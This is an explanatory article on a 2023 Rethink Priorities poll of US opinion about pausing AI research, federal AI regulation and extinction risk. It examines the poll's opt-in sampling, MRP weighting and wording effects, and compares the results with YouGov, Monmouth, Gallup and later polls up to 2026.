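# Rethink Priorities' 2023 US poll on an AI pause and extinction risk

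## Why the poll was done and how its estimates were made

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, polled American adults about artificial intelligence (AI), including a proposed pause in AI research and the chance that AI might cause human extinction. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. These percentages come from a statistical model fitted to the answers of 2,444 paid volunteers, so their accuracy depends on the model and the volunteers as well as on the questions.

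An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, prompted the poll. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, earlier that month. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause covering every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter stated that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures.

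On 29 March, hundreds of figures from AI and technology signed an open letter proposing an AI pause, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute. On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about the proposal, in a question that cited the signatories' fears and no opposing view. After criticism of that poll, YouGov ran a second one on 7–11 April with altered questions, and again found far more support than opposition.

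Rethink Priorities' poll followed within days. Elsey and Moss describe it as a conceptual replication, a repeat that tests the same idea with deliberately different questions or methods. If a finding holds despite the changes, it probably does not depend on one pollster's phrasing. A different result is hard to explain, though, because the sample, weighting, wording and answer options all changed at once.

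The questionnaire covered seven subjects: a pause on certain kinds of AI research, regulation by a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, everyday worry about AI's negative effects, how likely AI is to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people, the most likely cause of human extinction, and whether AI will do more good or more harm. Some questions drew on earlier polls by Monmouth University and by MITRE-Harris.

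The published versions of the report give two dates for the poll's fieldwork, and 14 April 2023 is much better supported than 21 April. Elsey and Moss's report, published on 22 May 2023, gives 14 April throughout, including in its formal disclosure of data-collection dates. The version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the body and methodological appendix. The one-week difference would matter only to someone comparing the answers with particular news stories.

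### Recruiting the respondents

Rethink Priorities recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website where registered users take part in research studies for pay. The sample was therefore opt-in, not drawn at random from the population. Rethink Priorities accepted anyone registered as a US resident aged 18 or over and set no quotas to match the sample to the national proportions of men and women or of young and old.

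Users browsing the site saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes". It was deliberately vague because people with strong feelings about AI would have been more likely to click on a title that mentioned it. The survey was in English, took about five minutes and paid £0.75, or roughly $0.93.

In all, 2,523 people responded. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, one at the start and one among the demographic questions near the end. Elsey and Moss excluded about 3% of respondents for failing a check, not finishing or not meeting the other criteria, which left 2,444.

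Researchers disagree on how much such checks help. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, advised against them on Prolific after finding that they lengthened surveys without bringing the answers closer to those of the general public. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, which compared Prolific with eight other sources, favoured two simple checks at the start of a survey. So few people were excluded from this poll that the choice can hardly have changed the national figures.

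The lack of quotas is more serious. According to the same nine-source comparison, samples built on demographic quotas resembled the public more closely, even in attitudes the quotas did not cover, though their respondents answered less carefully. Rethink Priorities had to adjust its results statistically afterwards to compensate.

### From 2,444 answers to a national estimate

Rethink Priorities made its estimates using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models answers by demographic group and then averages the groups, weighted by their share of the population.

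The first step is a regression, which estimates how people's characteristics relate to their answers. Elsey and Moss used age bracket, sex, race, education, household income, political party, region, state (counting the District of Columbia), and the Republican share of the state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. They also included interactions between sex and race and between education and age, so that, for example, the gap between graduates and others could be wider among older people than among younger people.

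So many characteristics cut a sample into very thin slices. Spread over 50 states and the District of Columbia, 2,444 people come to about 48 per state, and many narrower combinations contain nobody at all. The "multilevel" part of the method deals with this by pulling the estimate for a thin group towards what the rest of the data would predict for it. In a simplified version, the weight $w$ that a state's own respondents receive is

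$$w = \frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents in the state, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer and $\tau^2$ the variance between states. Take some invented numbers. Suppose opinion divides about evenly, which makes $\sigma^2$ 0.25, and states typically differ by five percentage points, which makes $\tau^2$ 0.0025. A state with four respondents then gets a weight of about 4%. If all four favour a pause where the model predicts 50%, the estimate for that state rises only to about 52%. With 250 respondents the weight would be 71%, and the state would mostly speak for itself.

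Poststratification is the second step. The model supplies an estimate for every combination of characteristics, and the analyst averages these estimates according to how many people in the country fit each combination:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_j N_j \hat{\theta}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of US adults in group $j$ and $\hat{\theta}_j$ is the estimated support in that group. The formula multiplies each group's size by its estimated support, adds up the results, and divides by the total population.

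An invented example with only two groups shows the effect. Imagine a sample that is 60% male, in which 45% of men and 57% of women support a pause. The raw figure is 0.60 × 45 + 0.40 × 57, or 49.8%. If men are really 49% of adults, the reweighted figure is 0.49 × 45 + 0.51 × 57, or 51.1%. Nobody's answer has changed, but the women now count for as much as they should. (Prolific's actual imbalance ran the other way when Tang and colleagues looked at it: its US pool held more than twice as many women as men.)

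Elsey and Moss took the group sizes from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. That survey does not record party affiliation, so they fitted a second multilevel regression to data from the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of political attitudes. They used this regression to estimate the shares of Democrats, Republicans and others within each census group.

The estimates assume that, within each group, people on Prolific answer much like people who are not. In the invented example, if men on Prolific were unusually fond of AI, so that 45% of them supported a pause compared with 50% of all men, the true national figure would be 53.6%. The formula would still give 51.1%, and recruiting ten times as many people from Prolific would not correct the error.

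### What the intervals cover

Elsey and Moss gave each estimate a 95% interval. Their Bayesian model produces a distribution of plausible values for each percentage, and the interval is the narrowest range that contains 95% of that distribution. They rounded the central estimates to whole numbers but reported the ends of the intervals to one decimal place, so that rounding would not make an interval look narrower than it was. They gave no overall margin of error for the poll because the intervals vary in width.

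For a simple random sample of 2,444 people and a percentage near 50, the textbook margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 2444}$, or about ±2 points, but this is only a guide. The margin shrinks as a percentage moves away from 50, to about ±1.1 points for an answer that 9% of people give. Reweighting tends to widen it, because a few respondents from an underrepresented group stand in for many people, while the pooling in the regression can narrow it.

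More fundamentally, the formula assumes a random sample, which the poll did not use. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main US body, has called margins of sampling error for opt-in samples "misleading", as the pollster Langer (2026) reminded its annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research*. AAPOR's code does allow measures of precision for such samples if the pollster defines the measures, describes the underlying model and explains how its assumptions were checked. Elsey and Moss meet most of these conditions. They define the intervals, list the predictors and name the population data, but they offer one test of the assumptions, which concerns internet use.

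### The internet-use check

The poll was conducted online, so it only reached people who use the internet. Elsey and Moss cite a 2021 Pew Research Center estimate that about 7% of US adults never do. They could not include internet use in the MRP model, but they had asked respondents how often they went online. They therefore made a second set of estimates by ordinary weighting, with frequency of internet use as one of the weighting variables, and found little if any difference between the two sets.

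Elsey and Moss also looked at whether infrequent internet users thought differently, holding other characteristics constant. They differed on some questions, where they tended to be more concerned about AI. The researchers conclude that the poll probably does not exaggerate public concern. People who never go online are missing from both sets of estimates, but this can have only a limited effect. If 7% of adults differed from everyone else by 30 points, the national figure would move by about 2 points.

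The check is useful, but it covers only how often people use the internet. People who go online equally often can still differ in what they do there and how much they know about the internet. *Replication* found that Prolific users were more technically minded than the general public. YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were much more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used them. If Prolific has a higher share of frequent AI users than the public does, the poll could overstate concern, the opposite of what the internet-use figures suggest, so the direction of any bias is unclear. *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (2024) found that opt-in samples misjudged how Americans get their internet access, and it recommends that surveys of attitudes to internet technology recruit at least part of their sample randomly.

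### What weighting cannot repair

The best general evidence on opt-in accuracy comes from Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three samples came from panels recruited by randomly selecting home addresses, and three came from opt-in suppliers. Pew compared the weighted results with 28 benchmarks from government data, on topics such as voting, health and employment. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6. The opt-in error averaged 11.2 points among adults under 30 and 10.8 among Hispanic adults.

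According to slides on the same study, Pew Research Center weighted every sample on 12 variables, including frequency of internet use. So a sample can pass the kind of check that Elsey and Moss ran and still give estimates that are off by several points.

Pew traced much of the error to what it calls "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and mostly say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the other panels. Someone who answers questions about food stamps carelessly may be just as careless about age and ethnicity. MRP groups respondents by those answers as given, so a false answer puts the respondent in the wrong group before the averaging begins.

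It is hard to say how much of this applies to Prolific. Pew withheld its suppliers' names, and its opt-in samples came from panels and marketplaces that may work quite differently from Prolific. Its benchmarks were also facts about people's lives, whereas Rethink Priorities asked about opinions, for which no official figures exist. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the detailed account of the study, cautions that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme might have changed the samples' relative accuracy.

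*Replication* is more directly relevant to the poll. Tang and colleagues put 30 questions about online privacy and security to two Prolific samples of 800 people and compared the answers with those of 4,272 people in a random-sample survey by Pew. The Prolific answers were generally representative on experiences, perceptions and beliefs, but far off on technical knowledge and social media use. This is encouraging for Rethink Priorities' poll, since most of its questions are about perceptions and beliefs. However, the poll's subject is technical, and its sample was not balanced by gender, while both of Tang and colleagues' Prolific samples were balanced at least by gender.

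Elsey and Moss point to MRP's record in elections, citing a 2015 paper by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman on forecasting from unrepresentative polls. But elections suit MRP unusually well because party and demography strongly predict votes. Support for an AI pause did not vary by party in Rethink Priorities' data, so adjusting for party, one of the model's most powerful variables, could do little to correct the estimate. Other adjustments have had discouraging results. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reweighted Pew's three opt-in samples by estimating, from age, gender, race, education and region, how likely each person was to have ended up in the sample. This did not reduce the errors, and in one sample the average error was 9.1 with the new weights and 8.7 with Pew's own. The paper did not test MRP, but its method relies on much the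 same assumption about what sets volunteers apart. Langer lists eight studies in which adjustment did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

It would be reasonable to allow the poll's national figures several points of error beyond their published intervals. If support for a pause were 5.8 points lower and opposition 5.8 points higher, supporters would still lead by 45% to 31%, but they would no longer be a majority. Differences between age groups deserve more suspicion because opt-in samples were so inaccurate for young adults.

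AI-generated answers probably did not affect this poll much, because the tools for producing them were new in April 2023. Langer cites two studies from 2026 that found such answers in 4.4% and 6% of cases on Prolific, so anyone repeating the survey today would have to screen for them.

### Who paid for the poll

Rethink Priorities, a registered non-profit organisation, both funded and carried out the research. Elsey and Moss state that it takes no money from candidates or party committees and does no polling for them. It does have a stake in the subject, however. Its press release about this poll and two later studies, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), lists AI among the areas in which it tries to guide policymakers and philanthropists. Elsey and Moss also suggest that their estimates could inform advocacy on reducing AI risk.

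For this kind of reason, the research group AI Impacts included a note beside the poll in its list *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024). The note says that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. AI Impacts offers no evidence that this happened. Some of the published findings were also inconvenient for people campaigning about AI risk: most respondents worried little about AI in daily life, and more expected it to do good than harm. That counts against slanted reporting within this poll, but it cannot show whether other polls went unpublished. Slanted questions are easier to check for, since Elsey and Moss published the wording and answer options with their results.

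## Support for a pause and the effect of question wording

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 69% of US adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. Among respondents, 41% supported a pause strongly and 28% somewhat, while 9% opposed it somewhat and 4% strongly. The other 18% were not sure.

YouGov told its 20,810 respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. Critics objected that this would push people towards support, since those who knew little about AI could base their answers only on the signatories' fears.

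### YouGov's three wordings

YouGov tested the objection on 7–11 April by splitting a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens at random among three versions of the question. The first had no introduction and asked for people's view of "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The second repeated the wording of 3 April. The third kept that wording and added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits.

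Support was 57% with no introduction, 61% with the supporters' view alone and 60% with both views. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried. (Elsey and Moss give the ranges as 58–61% and 19–23%; the one-point differences probably come from rounding.)

Because YouGov assigned the versions at random, any difference between the groups must come from the wording or from chance. But each group had only about 333 people, so chance could do a lot. For two groups of that size with support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference is

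$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{333} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{333}} \approx 0.074$$

or about 7.4 points, and weighting probably takes it nearer to 8. A real effect of 8 points would escape notice about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it would have to be about 11 points.

Support was one point lower when YouGov included the critics' view. The true effect of including that view could plausibly be anywhere from an eight-point drop to a six-point rise, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

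Support for the 3 April wording fell from 69% in YouGov's first poll to 61% in its second, about a week later. This gap was larger than that between any two of the three wordings, and chance would explain only about five points of difference between samples of these sizes. YouGov points out that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out, but other differences could also have contributed. People in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the second had just considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. The second poll also excluded adults who were not citizens.

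### Rethink Priorities' more neutral question

Elsey and Moss kept most of YouGov's framing but made two changes to reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the questioner wants. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and left out the figure of 1,000. They also added a short statement of the opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders" so that both sides had similar authority. Respondents could also choose a neutral answer or "don't know".

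The table sets their result beside YouGov's. The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll (2023) | Views given in the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Supporters' | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Supporters' | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
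| YouGov, 7–11 April | Both | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Both | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. YouGov's experiment is little evidence for this, because adding the critics' view there made almost no difference. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because YouGov's balanced version still mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and described the other side only as "critics", which is less persuasive than "other technology leaders". The groups were also small enough that an effect of several points could have gone undetected.

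The neutral option is another possible explanation, since YouGov offered none. Lukewarm supporters can choose a middle answer instead, and they outnumbered lukewarm opponents by three to one in the first YouGov poll. However, many of those who chose the neutral option would probably otherwise have said they were unsure. Only 4% chose "don't know" in Rethink Priorities' poll, and the neutral and unsure together came to 24%, four points more than the unsure share in YouGov's balanced version.

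A neutral option also cannot explain why opposition was higher. Adding an answer can draw people away from "oppose", but there is no obvious way for it to make more people choose "oppose". Support was nine points lower than in YouGov's balanced version, with about five points corresponding to extra opposition and four to extra people taking no side. The five-point gap in opposition is only just larger than chance would produce, so this argument is weak on its own. The gap in support among people who took a side, 67% against 75%, is somewhat clearer.

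Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap between the polls. On all three of its question wordings, YouGov found that people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were more likely than others to oppose a pause and much less likely to be unsure. If Prolific's users include a larger share of such people, that could explain the higher opposition and the small number of "don't know" answers. It would not explain the lower support, because frequent users in YouGov's poll supported a pause at least as often as everyone else.

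The date is a weaker explanation, because Rethink Priorities ran its poll only three days after YouGov finished its poll of 7–11 April, and YouGov's results later that year were close to its April results.

The polls differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate the causes. Rethink Priorities could have isolated the effect of wording by giving half of its own respondents YouGov's question. The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that Elsey and Moss put first, that supporters considerably outnumbered opponents under every version. It is less certain whether supporters were a majority and, if so, how large a one.

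### Who supported a pause

Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every demographic group that Elsey and Moss examined. The clearest division was by sex, with men about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Overall opposition was 25%, which implies that roughly 30% of men and 20% of women were opposed. The oldest age group was the most supportive.

Elsey and Moss found no difference in support for a pause by political party, although Democrats were keener than others on federal regulation of AI. They suggest that respondents may have pictured the laboratories pausing on their own, without government involvement. This explanation is speculative but plausible, because the pause letter asked the laboratories to act first and governments to step in only if they did not.

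Rethink Priorities then used multiple regression to examine which attitudes went with support for a pause. This method estimates how an outcome differs with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The outcome was the answer to the pause question, and the predictors of interest were answers to the poll's other AI questions. The model also adjusted for demographic characteristics and political party.

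Those other answers are ordered categories, not measurements. The poll's worry question, for example, ran from "not at all" through "only a little bit" and "a fair amount" to "a lot" and "nearly all the time". There is no reason to think that the steps between these answers are equal. Elsey and Moss therefore used what statisticians call monotonic effects, which allow the steps to differ in size but require them all to point in the same direction. In the usual form, a person in category $x$, counting up from zero, has the following amount added to the model's prediction:

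$$b\sum_{i=1}^{x}\zeta_i \qquad \text{with } \zeta_i \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{D}\zeta_i = 1$$

Here $b$ is the total effect of moving from the lowest answer to the highest, $D$ is the number of steps between them, and $\zeta_i$ is the share of the effect that belongs to step $i$. The worry question has five answers, so $D = 4$. With made-up shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, moving from no worry to a little would account for half of the total effect.

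Elsey and Moss used their fitted model to predict how support for a pause varied with people's answers about AI. They varied one answer at a time, held the others at their middle values in the sample, and averaged the predictions over the demographic groups. Predicted support rose with expected harm from AI, worry about AI, and the perceived likelihood of extinction within 50 years. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

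This is the pattern one would expect if people wanted a pause because they feared AI, but the regression cannot establish that. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, and a general dislike of AI or of technology companies could have affected every answer. Older respondents were less likely to think AI would cause extinction, yet the oldest group was the most in favour of a pause, so they must have had some other reason to support one.

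### Did people have an opinion to report?

Elsey and Moss call their results preliminary, partly because the subject was complicated and probably new to most respondents. They worry about pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot when they had no prior view. Their report links to the best-known demonstration, *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, by George Bishop and colleagues (1980). Bishop's team asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

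The pause had really been proposed, but many people may have known little about it. A Monmouth University poll in AI Impacts' list found that in January 2023 only 60% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems. Awareness must have grown by April, but Rethink Priorities estimated that 76% of adults took a side on pausing AI research just three weeks after the letter that proposed it, and it is unlikely that all of them had considered the question before.

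A pseudo-opinion can reflect a real preference rather than a random answer. Someone who has never heard of the letter may still prefer caution with unfamiliar technology, even if they are applying that preference to AI for the first time. YouGov's figures stayed steady, which suggests that most answers rested on a preference of this kind. But totals can stay steady while people change their minds in both directions, and they don't show whether anyone would keep their view after hearing the drawbacks of a pause. Elsey and Moss had begun a qualitative project to find out how people thought about the questions.

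### Other questions about slowing AI in 2023

YouGov repeated its question twice that year, in June and August. According to AI Impacts, 56% of 2,000 adults supported a six-month pause in June and 20% opposed it. In August, 58% of 1,000 citizens supported it and 19% opposed it. Strong support rose from 30% to 36% between the two polls. Overall support had barely changed since the second April poll, despite months of news about AI.

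Changing the policy made more difference than changing the introduction had. In July the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. Of these, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. The prospect of legal enforcement may have put some people off. "Advanced" research could also have sounded broader or more valuable than "some kinds of AI development". The result is very close to Rethink Priorities' 51% and 25%, possibly by coincidence, since the two questions had little in common.

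In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of voters said that developers should slow down and 12% said that they should go faster. Support for slowing down was 23 points higher than support for an enforced pause. Both questions went to the same sample, so differences between pollsters cannot explain the gap. Many people evidently want slower progress without wanting the law to halt it.

Even the 72% figure depends on which answers were offered. In March, the polling and policy firm Public First included a middle option, and 33% chose slowing down, 11% speeding up and 39% continuing at around the same pace. Some opinions may have shifted between March and July, but the lack of a middle option in the July poll probably explains much of the difference.

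Public First also asked about banning new research into AI, which 24% thought was a good idea and 48% thought was a bad one. In *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of that year's polls, AI Impacts concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

### Where opinion stands in late 2026

Americans now commonly tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. The best recent evidence is a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted on 24–28 September 2026. Respondents came from a panel recruited by random sampling, which avoids the main weakness of the 2023 polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace.

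Other pollsters have found much the same. In February, *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) described a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* put the figure at 71% in May (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*).

According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans now think AI is developing too fast. This does not show that party opinion on a pause has split since 2023, because Rethink Priorities asked a different question. The political setting has changed, however. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of the companies building the most powerful models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to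 China. Respondents today would see Rethink Priorities' contrast between some technology leaders and others differently.

Many people think AI is moving too fast and also want someone to slow it down. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that, in an earlier survey for Fox News, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" is easy to agree with, and a careful approach need not be slow. Mentioning China may have done little to offset the word's appeal, since slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll rated competing with China as a highly important aim of AI policy.

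The most recent questions about a pause alone date from 2025 and included conditions that the 2023 questions lacked. The survey company Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults that July and August and reported in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* that 67% favoured and 16% opposed a pause on systems able to outperform people at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight gave no opposing view and mentioned that "some experts" had proposed the idea. In October the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had published the pause letter, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe.

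These figures are higher than YouGov's in the summer of 2023, but they are poor evidence that support has grown. Asking about a pause until AI is safe gives respondents a reason to agree, and systems that outperform people sound more alarming than "some kinds of AI development". A new poll would need to reuse one of the 2023 wordings to measure any change.

Proposals for a ban have narrowed from AI research in general to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Voters who back the bill may care mainly about one part of it, so the 68% figure does not measure support for the pause or the ban alone.

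Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence in late September. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. People can oppose companies building superintelligence without supporting a law against it, so support for an enforceable ban could well be lower, just as support for a legally enforced pause was lower than support for slowing down in 2023.

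## Regulation, and whether AI will do more good than harm

Regulation is a milder demand than a pause, because companies can keep developing AI under supervision. It was also more popular in April 2023. Elsey and Moss estimated that 70% of US adults thought a federal agency should regulate AI, 21% thought it should not and 9% did not know. They adapted this question, and another on whether AI would do more good than harm, from a telephone poll of 805 adults that Monmouth University (2023) conducted on 26–30 January. Their results were more favourable than Monmouth's to both regulation and AI.

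### An agency like the FDA

Both polls compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. An AI agency on the same model might be able to keep a product off the market, but neither question included this detail.

Monmouth found 55% in favour of such an agency and 41% opposed. The table adds other polls from the period, most from AI Impacts' list. Its last column excludes people who took neither side.

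| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE-Harris, November 2022 | Regulation to protect consumers | 82% | not reported | – |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | A federal agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March 2023 | Creating a new agency like the FDA for new AI models | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March 2023 | Creating a dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 70% |
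| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | A federal agency like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | A federal agency for the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 80% |

The 82% figure is the highest and the least informative. It comes from an online Harris Poll survey for MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, which asked 2,050 adults whether they agreed that AI "should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". The statement mentions a benefit of regulation but no drawback, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. At least 70% also agreed with each of three companion statements, one of which was that AI's main purpose is to assist and empower consumers. Only 48% called today's AI safe and secure, however, so respondents did not agree with everything. MITRE describes the 82% as support for government regulation, as do Elsey and Moss, but the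 statement did not mention the government.

Public First asked 2,052 adults whether creating a new agency was a good or a bad idea. Support reached only 50%, perhaps because some people who want regulation dislike adding another bureaucracy. Opposition was also low, because 27% chose neither answer. Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, surveyed 1,194 likely voters and gave them a neutral description first.

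Among people who took a side, support was between 68% and 80% in the four polls from March to July and 57% in Monmouth's. Monmouth's result is therefore the outlier on this question, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Monmouth's margin of error was ±5.7 points, as wide as for a simple random sample of about 300 people, but its figure for support was 15 points lower than Rethink Priorities'.

Wording may have contributed to the difference between the polls. Monmouth asked whether people would "favor or oppose" the agency, which reminds them that opposition is an option. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI and put the FDA comparison in brackets, so people who wanted any kind of regulation could easily say yes. Question order is a less likely cause, because Monmouth's respondents had just considered armed drones, robotic nurses and AI making safety decisions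 at nuclear power plants, which would probably have made regulation more attractive.

Monmouth's poll was also the only one of the five conducted by telephone and the only one conducted before GPT-4 and the pause letter. These polls cannot separate the two explanations.

People can support regulating AI but want the government's role to be limited. In an April 2023 Ipsos poll, 69% supported an oversight body for AI, but 38% wanted the government to have a major role in oversight and 49% preferred a minor one. Yet 74% supported making developers obtain licences or certifications, so many respondents apparently did not consider licensing a major role. In a Fox News poll that month, 76% of registered voters considered federal regulation of AI very or somewhat important, but 59% had little or no confidence that the government could do it properly.

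### Who wanted regulation

In Rethink Priorities' poll, women were more likely than men to support regulation, and Democrats were more likely to support it than Republicans or independents. Monmouth found a wide party gap, with 70% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 36% of Republicans favouring the agency.

Party made no difference to support for a pause, perhaps because people pictured a voluntary one. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people may have objected to the FDA as a model. MITRE's poll is consistent with either explanation. Protection from unsafe or ineffective AI systems was important to 93% of Democrats and 94% of Republicans, so the parties seem to have disagreed more about federal agencies than about protection. A pollster would have to leave out the FDA comparison for half the sample to find out whether the comparison itself put Republicans off.

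In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favoured the agency, compared with just under half of older adults. Rethink Priorities' estimate of support could therefore be too high, even after reweighting the sample by age, if older people who take paid online surveys think about technology more like younger adults do.

Elsey and Moss also used the regression method from their pause analysis to test which attitudes were associated with support for regulation. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose it. Worry about AI and belief that it could cause extinction tended to go with support, but these links were not robust. Most respondents worried little about AI, which means many supporters of regulation cannot have been very worried. This is not surprising, since people can want the government to check medicines without being afraid of them.

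### More good or more harm?

Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected an even balance, while 2% gave no opinion. An earlier Monmouth poll found 9%, 41% and 46% for the first three answers. Elsey and Moss call this their largest departure from earlier polls and say the cause is unclear.

They suggest several possible causes, and a survey from the following month helps to test them. Marken and Nicola report in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* that Gallup asked 5,458 adults a similar question online on 8–15 May 2023. Bentley University, Gallup's partner in the survey, says the panel is not opt-in.

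| | Monmouth, January 2023 | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Gallup, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Telephone, random sample | Online, paid volunteers | Online, randomly recruited panel |
| Answers offered | Three: more good, more harm, about equal | Several degrees of good and harm, with a neutral middle | Three: more good, more harm, equal |
| More good | 9% | 48% | 10% |
| Equal or neutral | 46% | 19% | 50% |
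| More harm | 41% | 31% | 40% |

Gallup's survey was online and still matched Monmouth's, so telephone interviewing cannot be the main reason for Monmouth's result. Sample size cannot be the main reason either, because Gallup's sample was more than twice as large as Rethink Priorities'. A smaller sample makes an estimate noisier without pushing it in a particular direction, and a gap of 39 points is about ten times what chance would plausibly produce.

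The timing of the polls doesn't explain the difference either, because optimism would have had to rise from 9% to 48% between January and April and then fall to 10% by May. Monmouth's figures had barely changed since 2015, when 11% expected more good, 42% more harm and 43% equal amounts.

Elsey and Moss also point to Monmouth's description of AI, which might have made people imagine hostile machines. Just before the good-or-harm question, interviewers said that people sometimes described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". The question then began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", as though AI did not yet exist. This might well have alarmed some people, but Marken and Nicola report that optimism was just as rare about what AI does now, in a survey that also covered everyday tasks such as recommending products. Monmouth's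 wording is therefore probably not the main reason so few people were optimistic.

The answer scale is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Monmouth offered three answers, while Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm. Someone who leans slightly towards good may choose "about equal" from a list of three but a mildly positive answer from a longer list. Elsey and Moss thought the longer list might have increased the share choosing the middle, but that share was 27 points lower than Monmouth's. Even if all 27 points had moved to the positive side, Monmouth's 9% would have risen only to 36%.

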